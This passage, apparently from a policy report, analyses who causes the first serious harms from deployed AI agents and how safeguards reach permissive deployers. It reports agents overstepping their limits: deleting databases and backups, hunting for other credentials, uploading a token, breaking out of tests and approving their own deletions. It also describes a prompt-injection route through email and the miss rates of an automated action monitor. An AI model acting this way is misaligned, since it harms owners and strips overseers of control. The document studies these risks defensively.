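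Uneven reporting could change the count substantially. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public hears about half of all incidents at small deployers but only one in 20 at large companies. The four small cases and three large ones would then represent 8 and 60 actual incidents, so most incidents would have happened at large companies. But if there were 2,000 small deployments and 100,000 large ones, the small ones would have 4 incidents per 1,000 deployments, nearly seven times the large ones' rate of 0.6. Nobody has published the real reporting rates or deployment counts, so we can't tell from the record which group has the higher incident rate.

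Late disclosure also makes the recorded order of events unreliable. Amazon's outage became public about two months after it happened, whereas Lemkin described his experiment in posts at the time. A large company may have had an earlier accident that it never disclosed, but that accident would not count as the first notable harm because outsiders never heard about it. The first notable harm is therefore likely to come from people who post about their own accidents, even if they are no more accident-prone than anyone else. A severe harm would be harder to keep quiet, so publicity should have less influence on which group appears to cause the first severe harm.

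## Whether early incidents make other adopters more careful

A small accident at one deployer could postpone a larger one elsewhere if other deployers hear about it and take precautions. This happened among AI companies in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to review its own tests and find three incidents it had missed.

A loss protects others in this way only if it becomes public and outsiders understand what caused it. Other deployers must then recognise that the same thing could happen to them, and change their agents' settings, their contracts with suppliers or their plans. Unlike most deployers, Anthropic was well placed to do all this, because it ran the same kind of tests as OpenAI and had kept the logs.

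### Where the lesson gets lost

Most incidents probably never become public. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) describes a survey of 804 decision-makers at large organisations that run agents. Of these, 98 per cent, or about 788, said their organisation had had a disruptive incident involving an agent. The Agent Incident Registry contains only 94 events, excluding demonstrations and reported flaws. The survey may exaggerate the gap, since "disruptive" could cover trivial faults and Rubrik, which supported the survey, sells tools for undoing agents' mistakes. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls* cites a second survey, commissioned by a vendor, in which 47 per cent of organisations reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Even that lower rate, applied to 804 organisations, would give about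 four times the registry's total.

Other firms learn less from a public incident if people disagree about its cause. Crane and Railway disagreed about who was to blame for PocketOS's loss, but either account gives other firms a reason to check their tokens. Amazon, by contrast, said it was a coincidence that AI was involved in its Kiro outage. Firms that believe this may check their access permissions but have no reason to supervise agents more closely.

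Firms may also fail to see that they have the same weakness. In a survey of 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, 26 per cent admitted they could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*). The cautious bank might read about a deleted database and conclude that it is safe because its official agent has read-only rights, while a clerk runs an unauthorised one on a work laptop.

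Even firms that have had an AI incident often don't change their policies. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey of executives at large organisations in Europe and the Middle East, 80 per cent of whom said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of that group said they had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Nordqvist points out that the others may have retrained staff or changed their software instead. Still, if most firms don't revise their policies after their own incidents, news of another firm's incident is unlikely to have a greater effect.

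### What vendors and advisers changed

Vendors can protect customers who never hear about an accident, because a change to the product reaches everyone who uses it. Within days of the loss of Lemkin's database, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

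Anthropic built auto mode, an automated check that can replace human approval in Claude Code, in response to accidents inside the company. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agents deleting shared code after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's access token to a computing cluster and trying to alter a production database. A separate model now reviews potentially harmful actions before they run in auto mode. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower one decides whether to block it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

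In tests on Anthropic employees' real work, auto mode blocked only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. It missed 17 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, but the tests included only 52 such actions, so the true figure could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Blocking about five in six of these actions is a big improvement for somebody who had turned off all permission checks. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

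Claude Code's auto mode is designed to stop an agent that hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials. PocketOS lost its database this way, but it was running Claude through Cursor, another company's product, so a safeguard in Claude Code would not have protected it. When a vendor responds to an incident by adding a safeguard to one product, customers who use the same model through other products may not benefit.

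Advisers can pass on warnings too. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) gave OpenClaw a "Caution" rating in April because such an assistant becomes more useful with every account it can reach, so its owner keeps adding permissions. Thoughtworks applied the same warning to similar products from established vendors. It based the rating on OpenClaw's design rather than on any particular accident. It also called the idea "clearly compelling", so some clients may have taken the rating as encouragement to try a safer imitation.

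### Whether firms slowed down

Some firms became more cautious in the summer of 2026, at least in their plans. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. In July, 20 per cent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents expected to keep human approval of changes to live systems for the foreseeable future. In August the figure was 42 per cent.

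The timing fits a reaction to other organisations' incidents, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs between 21 July and 5 August. By the end of August, TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) was advising companies to ask how quickly they could stop an agent that went wrong. But Plumb notes that the surveys don't establish a cause, and many respondents' organisations had also had failures of their own. Among respondents whose organisations tested AI before release, 61 per cent said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

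The respondents were also volunteers, and different people took part each month. A change in who answered probably doesn't explain the whole result, since support for unreviewed changes also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases. But spending plans hardly changed. When asked which reliability investment would grow most, 31 per cent chose human review in July and 30 per cent in August.

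Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) links firms' caution to OpenAI's July incident, but its main figures come from a report that the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS published earlier in the year. In that report, only 12 per cent of 500 large firms were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Much of the caution therefore came before the incident.

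AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* reports that 86 per cent of organisations had postponed introducing agents, by nearly six months on average. They attributed the delays to problems with data security and data management, which AvePoint sells products to fix, and not to accidents at other organisations. Most large firms also do not intend to wait for suitable controls. *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%* (최, 2026), a Korean article on the IBM survey, reports that if adoption outpaced governance, 56 per cent would carry on within set risk limits and 33 per cent would postpone.

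### Why close calls can reassure people

Many of the publicised accidents ended with the data restored, which may have weakened their effect on other adopters. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn little from near misses, events in which chance helped to avert a failure, because managers count them as successes and then feel safer, although the statistical risk has not changed.

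Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of deleting a database in any week, and the backup works nine times in ten. The chance of permanently losing the data is then about 5 per cent a year. If the agent deletes the database and the backup works, the owner may feel reassured, but next year's risk is still about 5 per cent, and it will be higher if the owner then gives the agent more freedom.

People can also interpret a near miss as a warning. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, where good precautions prevented the accident, from "vulnerable" ones, where only luck did. The same event can look like either. A founder reading about PocketOS could conclude that hosting companies keep good backups, or that PocketOS was lucky Railway still had a copy. The first conclusion is the dangerous one, because people who saw near misses as disasters that did not occur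 underestimated later dangers and took more risks in research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

NASA responded very differently to the same fault on two shuttle flights. Insulating foam broke off during a flight of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that NASA did little to follow up. When foam broke off Columbia soon afterwards, the shuttle and its seven crew were lost, and the investigation led to 29 recommendations.

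Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 rocket and shuttle launches between 1957 and 2004 and found that organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they learned from a failure after a year, but only 34 per cent of what they learned from a success. At those rates, they would lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months.

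These figures cover organisations' own failures, so they are only indirect evidence that firms learn from each other's. If anything, they suggest that another firm's loss will have less effect, because most of the reasons to learn no longer apply. A launch company that loses a rocket has to find out why before it can fly again, whereas a firm that reads about PocketOS can carry on as before. Even an organisation's own warnings may not be enough, since OpenAI's did not prevent its agents from breaking out in July.

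Repeated approval requests can gradually make people less careful. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people became much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after dozens of other requests. Some firms in VentureBeat's survey now plan to keep human approval. If they respond to incidents by adding more requests, each request may get less attention.

### Pressure from competitors

Firms learn about their competitors' use of AI as well as their accidents, and news of adoption can encourage them to adopt AI rather than hold back. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such news on 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, and the guesses for their own country were on average 14 percentage points too low. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the real figures.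 Those firms planned to devote 10.13 per cent of their investment to AI over the next year, compared with 8.33 per cent in the other half. The increase came from the figures for domestic competitors, while those for foreign firms had no significant effect.

An earlier experiment, reported in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. About 1,500 of 3,000 Italian firms received the real adoption figures for their competitors. This increased plans to adopt robots but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* gives possible reasons. About half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Firms also often adopted AI experimentally, so a competitor's decision revealed little about whether AI was worth the money.

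The two studies also measured different outcomes. A firm that already plans to use AI cannot newly decide to adopt it, but it can decide to spend more, and only the European study would detect that. This difference may explain much of the conflict between their results, although the researchers also surveyed different firms at different times. Both experiments recorded intentions rather than actual spending, and neither was specifically about agents.

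Neither experiment told firms about their competitors' accidents, so we can't compare the two effects. But Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms copy competitors partly because they take adoption as a sign that a technology is profitable. If competitors publicise their use of agents and hide their losses, agents will look more profitable than they are. The startup with the unsupervised agent, for example, would see how many others run agents overnight but not how many lost data doing so.

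Pressure to keep up can also undo a firm's existing precautions. In the EY survey that Neely summarises, 47 per cent of respondents admitted that somebody had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90 per cent said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them.

### When learning keeps up with growth

Whether these lessons reduce the total number of incidents depends partly on how fast the number of deployers grows. Suppose each publicised incident cuts the average incident rate among cautious firms by 10 per cent. This could happen if 80 per cent of them hear about it, half of those understand the cause, half of those think it could happen to them, and this last group, a fifth of all cautious firms, halve their rates. After five such incidents, the average rate would be 59 per cent of its original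 level (0.9⁵). But if the number of cautious firms doubled in the meantime, their total incidents would still rise by 18 per cent (2 × 0.59 = 1.18).

The lessons still help, because incidents would otherwise have doubled. But the calculation assumes that a different, random fifth of firms responds each time. If the same attentive fifth responds to all five incidents, those firms become extremely safe while the rest don't change. The average rate then falls only to 81 per cent of the original, and total incidents rise by 61 per cent.

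The effect of this learning on severe harm also depends on who would cause the harm. The table shows the expected time until the first severe incident in two earlier examples, assuming that only cautious firms learn. The first example has 100 permissive deployers with little access to anything important, and 10,000 cautious firms. The second has 50 permissive deployers and 9,950 cautious ones, all with dangerous access.

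| Main source of severe incidents | Before any lessons | After five lessons | After five lessons, with twice as many cautious firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious firms | 48 months | 71 months | 42 months |
| Permissive deployers | 17 months | 19 months | 16 months |

If cautious firms are the main source of risk, the lessons from five small accidents can delay a severe one by nearly two years, though rapid growth in the number of firms would cancel the delay. Those lessons hardly matter if permissive deployers are the main source. In the second example, the wait for a severe accident would rise to 29 months if permissive deployers learned as much as everyone else and the number of firms stayed the same.

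Some evidence suggests that permissive deployers respond to warnings. CyberDesserts suggested that security warnings may have contributed to the fall in exposed OpenClaw installations in early 2026, though the size of that fall is uncertain. Founders who post about their own disasters may also reach other founders effectively. But a year after Lemkin's widely reported loss, some Codex users were still enabling full access without a sandbox and losing their files.

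An early accident is also more likely to delay a larger one if both have the same cause. Deleted databases have given people good reasons to keep backups their agents can't reach and to narrow the agents' credentials. Narrower credentials would help against many kinds of accident. A firm that only improves its backups will recover faster from the next deletion, but the backups won't help if its agent publishes the clinics' patient records.

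## Who caused the first serious harms of earlier technologies

The recorded accidents with agents are recent and mostly small, so we can learn little from them about who will cause the first severe one. Older technologies have longer records. To compare them fairly, we can take the first harm from each that changed law or practice, and ask who caused it, whether they were less careful than their peers, and how widely the technology was used at the time.

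This rule finds the date when people reacted, which may be later than the first harm. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) quotes the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who pointed out in 1937 that a recent drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people. Those cases had not changed the law. The rule also depends on what counts as one technology, which matters for thalidomide and the Boeing 737 MAX.

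### Four cases that fit a permissive minority

In 1937 several American companies began selling sulfanilamide, a drug that cures some bacterial infections. Patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder, but a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company reported demand for a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, not realising it was a deadly poison. The laboratory tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, because the law did not require toxicity tests. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". More than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats.

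Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the bottles, and with other officials they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. At the same death rate, the full amount would have killed more than 4,000 people. The FDA could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Congress had failed to agree on a stronger law since 1933, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*. After the deaths, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

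Massengill was clearly careless, since a few animal tests or a search of medical journals would have revealed the danger. It is less clear that anyone could have identified the firm as careless beforehand. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) recounts that a federal agent told Time magazine that the firm's staff "just throw drugs together", but this was after the deaths. Massengill replied that it had the best record of any drug company in America, and a doctor who had lost six patients still called it "great and reputable".

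The second case began in November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how weak security was on the internet. The worm was supposed to go unnoticed, so it checked whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would block it by making their computers always report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. The checks happened far more often than he expected, and so many copies built up that many machines slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

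The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 of about 60,000 computers. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors, traces this figure to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT. Somebody then applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost $100,000 to $10 million. It did no lasting damage, so the harm was notable but not severe. Later that month the Defense Department's research agency founded the Computer Emergency Response Team to coordinate the response to future attacks. A later GAO update records that the White House science office did not intend to follow the auditors' main recommendation, which was to create a group to set security policy for the whole internet.

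Morris was less careful than almost everyone else with an account, but he also broke into other people's computers on purpose, so the case is partly one of misuse. He determined when the incident happened, but how far the worm spread depended on many other people's neglect. The worm guessed weak passwords and used software flaws, and GAO found that many of the people who managed computers did so part-time and paid little attention to security.

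An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash* (2019) calls this the first death involving a self-driving vehicle. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of the road. But several safeguards were also missing. The car's emergency brake was disabled, and Uber had no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Managers rarely checked the videos that would have shown operators using phones.

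Uber stopped its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its right to test there a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December, it had two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. The crash had a less clear effect on the law. Safety assessments were still voluntary when the NTSB reported, and it urged federal regulators to make developers submit them.

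Several dozen developers were testing automated vehicles at the time, and nobody was selling cars that could drive without human monitoring. Uber had a reputation for being lax, but other developers may have been lax too. By late 2019, 62 developers had permits to test in California, while only 16 had filed the voluntary federal assessment. Uber was also a substantial developer, with more than 1,000 people in its self-driving division.

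He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, produced the first children from gene-edited embryos in 2018. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that three children were born and that a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China* reports that he had forged ethics board approvals to recruit couples in which the man had HIV. The harm is hard to measure because the long-term effects of the edits are unknown. China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a specific crime.

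He Jiankui's case is the closest match to the unilateralist's curse, because one researcher went ahead while others held back. But according to Chemistry World, the court found that He and two colleagues knowingly broke the rules, which is worse than poor supervision.

Uber and He both acted before ordinary users had adopted the technology, so there was no cautious majority to compare them with. Their cases are good evidence that harm can come before widespread adoption. Massengill and Morris are better evidence about the role of a careless minority, since many others were already selling the same drug or using the same network.

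### The Cutter vaccine

The US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on 12 April 1955. *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case* (Offit, 2005) reports that five companies released several million doses that day, though the teaching site DocsTeach counts six approved companies. Within two weeks, vaccinated children in California and Idaho were developing polio. Investigators traced most of the defective doses to Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California that had not fully inactivated the virus.

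*The Cutter Incident* reports 40,000 cases of polio among more than 200,000 recipients of the defective vaccine, including 200 children left with some paralysis and ten who died. Offit counts 70,000 mild cases, and DocsTeach counts about 164 people paralysed. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April, and the national vaccination campaign temporarily stopped. According to Medical Xpress (2014), federal officials then increased their oversight of drug manufacturers.

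The case partly fits the idea of a careless minority, because one company's product failed while most of the others' did not. But Cutter had a licence, and its vaccine reached children through a government-approved mass programme. We also can't infer from the result alone that Cutter took less care than its competitors, because it may have used a similar process and had worse luck.

One manufacturer's mistake may have determined when the harm began, but mass adoption of the vaccine made it much more serious. About one child in 1,000 who received the defective vaccine was paralysed. If Cutter had supplied only a trial of 2,000 children, we would expect two cases of paralysis and probably no deaths.

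### Two cases of ordinary use

The German company Chemie Grünenthal developed thalidomide in 1954, and by 1957 doctors were prescribing it for anxiety, insomnia and nausea in pregnancy. Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago* that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when the American company Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.

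Doctors used thalidomide as its makers recommended, so the harm did not depend on an unusually permissive user. The makers look less careful. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that Merrell's application contained no data on long-term effects, and that its doctors' reports read more like testimonials than clinical studies. Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, refused to approve the drug, but about 20,000 American patients took it in unregulated trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

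Thalidomide's danger took years to recognise. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022) dates the first documented case to 1956, but Grünenthal did not withdraw the drug in Germany until November 1961. In 1962 Congress passed a law that made companies prove a drug was effective as well as safe. As in 1938, a bill was already pending when the disaster happened.

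Boeing's 737 MAX entered commercial service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Lion Air operated the first and Ethiopian Airlines the second, and both were carrying ordinary passengers. Regulators grounded the model in March 2019, and Congress tightened the rules for certifying aircraft the following year.

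The House committee blamed Boeing's engineers and managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that Boeing, under pressure to compete with a new Airbus plane, cut costs and kept to its production schedule. It also made faulty assumptions about MCAS, an automatic flight-control program unfamiliar to pilots. Boeing was careless in this project, but it was one of the most established companies in the industry, and a regulator had approved the plane.

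Thalidomide and the 737 MAX are stronger evidence about severe harm than about first harm. They count as first harms only if we treat a single drug and a single aircraft model as separate technologies. If we treat all medicines as one technology, the Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster came before thalidomide. Similarly, airliner crashes had been leading to changes in aviation rules for decades before the 737 MAX.

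### The cases compared

| Case | Who caused the harm | Use at the time | Less careful than peers? | People or systems harmed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | One of several US makers of the drug | The drug was popular, but the liquid was new | Probably | 105 to 107 deaths | A law requiring proof of safety before sale |
| Morris worm, 1988 | A graduate student | About 60,000 computers, mostly used for research | Yes, but he broke in deliberately | Perhaps 1,000 to 6,000 computers, with no lasting damage | An emergency response team |
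| Uber's test car, 2018 | A large company | Tests by several dozen developers | Probably | One death | A suspension, and stricter testing at Uber |
| He Jiankui's edited embryos, 2018 | A university researcher and two colleagues | None before this | Yes, but he broke rules deliberately | Three children with unknown long-term risks | Prison sentences, and later a specific crime |
| Cutter vaccine, 1955 | One of five or six licensed makers | Several million doses in a national programme | Unclear | At least 40,000 cases of polio and ten deaths | Closer federal oversight of manufacturers |
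| Thalidomide, 1957 to 1961 | Established drug companies | On sale in many countries | Unclear | More than 10,000 birth defects | A law requiring proof of effectiveness |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 to 2019 | An established manufacturer | Regular airline service | Unclear, despite serious failings | 346 deaths | Grounding, and stricter certification |

The four cases that fit the permissive-minority explanation together caused about 100 deaths, nearly all from the elixir. Thalidomide, the 737 MAX and the Cutter vaccine were approved, widely used products, and each did more damage than the Uber, Morris or He cases. This is consistent with a permissive minority causing the first notable harm and ordinary use causing the larger ones, but the choice of cases could easily have produced the same pattern.

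### What separates the two groups

The resources a technology requires limit who can cause harm with it. Morris needed a computer account and some skill, and Massengill needed a chemist and a solvent. Only large companies can build airliners, so one of them will almost inevitably cause the first serious harm from a new airliner. But companies with ample resources aren't always careful, as Uber's case shows.

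Whether harm spreads beyond the user is less helpful in telling the groups apart, because in all seven cases people who had no say in the decision bore most of the harm. The number of people affected depended mainly on how far the product or program could travel. Uber's car could injure only people in its path, whereas Massengill's elixir was shipped to 15 states.

The cases differ most clearly in how often the danger appeared. The elixir could kill anyone who drank enough of it, so doctors noticed within weeks. Thalidomide harmed babies only if their mothers took it at a certain stage of pregnancy, and the 737 MAX could make many safe flights between accidents. A small group of users may never encounter such a rare danger.

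Suppose 100 permissive deployers and 10,000 cautious firms each give their agents 1,000 tasks a year, and a hidden fault in the model causes serious damage once in 100,000 tasks. If supervision can't catch the fault, the permissive deployers will average one accident a year and the cautious firms 100, so there is about a 99 per cent chance that a cautious firm will have the first accident. If the cautious firms' supervisors instead prevent 99 of every 100 accidents, the two groups are equally likely to have the first one.

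Supervision protects a cautious majority only from faults that a supervisor can recognise. Airline pilots supervise a plane closely, but Boeing had not prepared them for how MCAS could fail. Many of the doctors who prescribed Elixir Sulfanilamide were also careful. They knew the drug well and had no reason to suspect the solvent.

### Why these cases cannot give a base rate

Four of the six clear cases fit the permissive minority, but this doesn't mean that permissive actors cause two thirds of first harms. All seven cases are famous disasters, and they may be famous partly because they had an obvious culprit. Even if the six clear cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 96 per cent.

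A few more cases could change the balance. Coca and colleagues also discuss Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 until 2004, when it withdrew the drug because of serious cardiovascular side effects. Vioxx would be another case of harm from an established company's product in ordinary use. On the other side, *Global and national actions to prevent trade in substandard and adulterated medicines* describes how more than 300 children in The Gambia, Uzbekistan and Indonesia died in 2022 after taking cough syrups that contained high levels of diethylene glycol and a related poison. Those manufacturers may well have been unusually careless, but cough syrup was not a new technology.

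Hindsight also makes whoever caused a disaster seem more unusual than they were. If all 62 developers with California permits had been equally careful, one of them would still have had the first fatal crash. Investigators would then have studied that company and probably found weaknesses, without knowing how many of the other 61 shared them. To find out whether careless companies cause more harm, we would need to know how many skipped the same precautions without causing harm. For Massengill, that would mean finding every firm in the 1930s that sold a new medicine without testing its toxicity.

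### Which features agents share

Like the Morris worm, AI agents are cheap to run, can act across a network, and can be started without a licence. A deployer can also misjudge a setting, as Morris misjudged his one-in-seven rule, and the agent may do a lot of damage before anyone can stop it. When an agent deletes a database, the owner usually finds out quickly, much as doctors soon noticed the elixir's effects. These features make an early harm from a permissive deployer more likely.

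But the model inside the agent is more like an airliner or a widely prescribed drug. Only a few companies can build a leading model, and thousands of firms may use it in good faith. If it has a rare fault that supervisors do not recognise, ordinary firms will probably encounter it first because they account for most of the use. So the better comparison depends on whether the harm comes from a deployer's settings or from the model itself.

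Agents also differ from all seven cases in ways that limit the analogy. The same agent program can work in a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist's home, so each industry may have its own first serious harm, caused by a different kind of deployer. Large organisations are already adopting agents, as they were not adopting self-driving cars in 2018, so the cautious majority has less time to learn from a minority's mistakes. A developer can withdraw a faulty hosted model far faster than the FDA could collect bottles of elixir, but cannot withdraw an open-weight model this way.

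## Which safeguards reach the most permissive deployers

Most safeguards miss some deployers. For example, withdrawing a hosted model does not affect anyone who runs an open-weight one. The deployers who supervise least are often among those missed, because they are more likely to ignore advice, change default settings or use models that nobody monitors.

### What the industry recommends

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the work of securing agents among several parties in its June 2026 brief, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Developers can train a model to follow its owner's instructions over those on a stranger's web page. Deployers can confine the agent to a sandbox, restrict its access and keep logs. Users decide which permissions to grant. The Forum also lists the outside services that agents deal with, such as shops and websites,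 but says much less about them.

The brief distinguishes probabilistic controls from deterministic ones. A program that scans incoming text for malicious instructions is probabilistic, because it catches only some attacks. A credential without delete permission is deterministic, because an attacker who manipulates the model still can't use that credential to delete anything. The Forum recommends putting some deterministic limits outside the agent's reasoning.

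One proposed rule is that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An email assistant normally has all three, so a stranger could email it instructions to forward the owner's private correspondence. The owner could restrict it to trusted senders or approved recipients, but that would make it less useful. The Forum also recommends that a human confirm irreversible actions, but warns that people who click through requests may create only "the illusion of oversight".

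This advice is voluntary. A bank with a security department will probably follow it, but the startup's founders have already rejected part of it by turning off confirmations, and a hobbyist may never see it.

### One deletion command, three deployers

Suppose the cautious bank, the startup with the clinics' appointment records and a hobbyist who keeps a charity's membership list all store data with the same hosting company. The bank and the startup use a hosted model, while the hobbyist runs an open-weight one at home. Each agent mistakes the live database for an unused copy and sends a command to delete it and its backups.

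| Safeguard | Who controls it | Bank | Startup | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and advice | The deployer, who can ignore it | Led the bank to restrict its agent | Ignored | Perhaps never seen |
| The model's own caution | The developer | May stop the command | May stop the command | May stop the command, unless somebody has trained the caution away |
| An automatic check in the agent software | The software's provider, though users may turn it off | Probably stops the command | Turned off | Absent from the hobbyist's software |
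| Limits on the agent's credentials | The deployer | Stops the command, because the agent has read-only rights | No limits | No limits |
| A week's delay before any deletion becomes permanent | The hosting company | Not needed | Leaves time to cancel | Leaves time to cancel |

The model's caution is unreliable here because the agent treats the deletion as cleanup. The provider's monitoring may not flag it either, since deleting a database is an ordinary request. Suspending the account afterwards would be too late to help the startup, as PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

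If the founders turned the automatic check back on, it might stop about five in six such commands, judging by Anthropic's small test of auto mode. The hosting company's delay would give the founders a chance to catch the rest, and it would protect the hobbyist equally well, because the company does not need to know which model sent the command or whether a person typed it.

### Where owners' limits fail

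Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices it in time. If the hosting company emails the founders a confirmation link and the agent manages their inbox, the agent can approve its own command. The company would have to request confirmation through a channel the agent can't reach, such as a founder's phone.

Delays also do not protect against disclosure. Once an agent with permission to read the clinics' records has posted them online, the hosting company cannot undo the exposure. To guard against this, the owner has to limit what each credential can read or how many records it can export.

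Owners of the systems that agents reach can be careless too. Irregular's tests accidentally reached a website that lacked common protections and so did little to limit the agents. If the hobbyist's agent wipes the hobbyist's own laptop, no outside owner can intervene.

Stricter limits inconvenience customers who intend to delete something, and a platform could use security as an excuse to shut out competitors' agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on the economics of agents acting for users, proposes holding platforms responsible for arbitrary exclusion as well as for negligent security. More generally, it assigns responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. In the example above, that is arguably the hosting company, since it could protect all its customers with a single change.

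### A limit built into downloadable weights

A developer can also try to limit an open-weight model before publishing it, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model had become better at hacking without anyone deliberately training it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, the company removed both but kept general coding tasks.

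Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The agent received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the agent's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test:

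| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competitor | 85.7% |

Without the data removal, further training would have raised the score by 57.2 percentage points. Removing the data reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and the released model still solves four in five tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested it on simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a leading closed model from June on three new networks, though neither completed the hardest.

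Moonshot's stated aim was the modest one of avoiding releases that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This aim ties the limit to the best existing models, so the permitted level of hacking skill will rise whenever they improve.

Filtering may work better for other dangerous skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from a model's training data. The model's general abilities did not suffer, and it resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training designed to restore the missing knowledge. Hacking is probably harder to remove because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. Moonshot's scores don't show how easily somebody could restore what the company took out.

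Filtering would not have saved the charity's membership list, because any model that can manage a database can also delete one. Removing hacking material could reduce the damage an agent does by breaking into systems its owner never connected it to, but it has little effect on mistakes made with valid credentials.

### Liability and deployers with few assets

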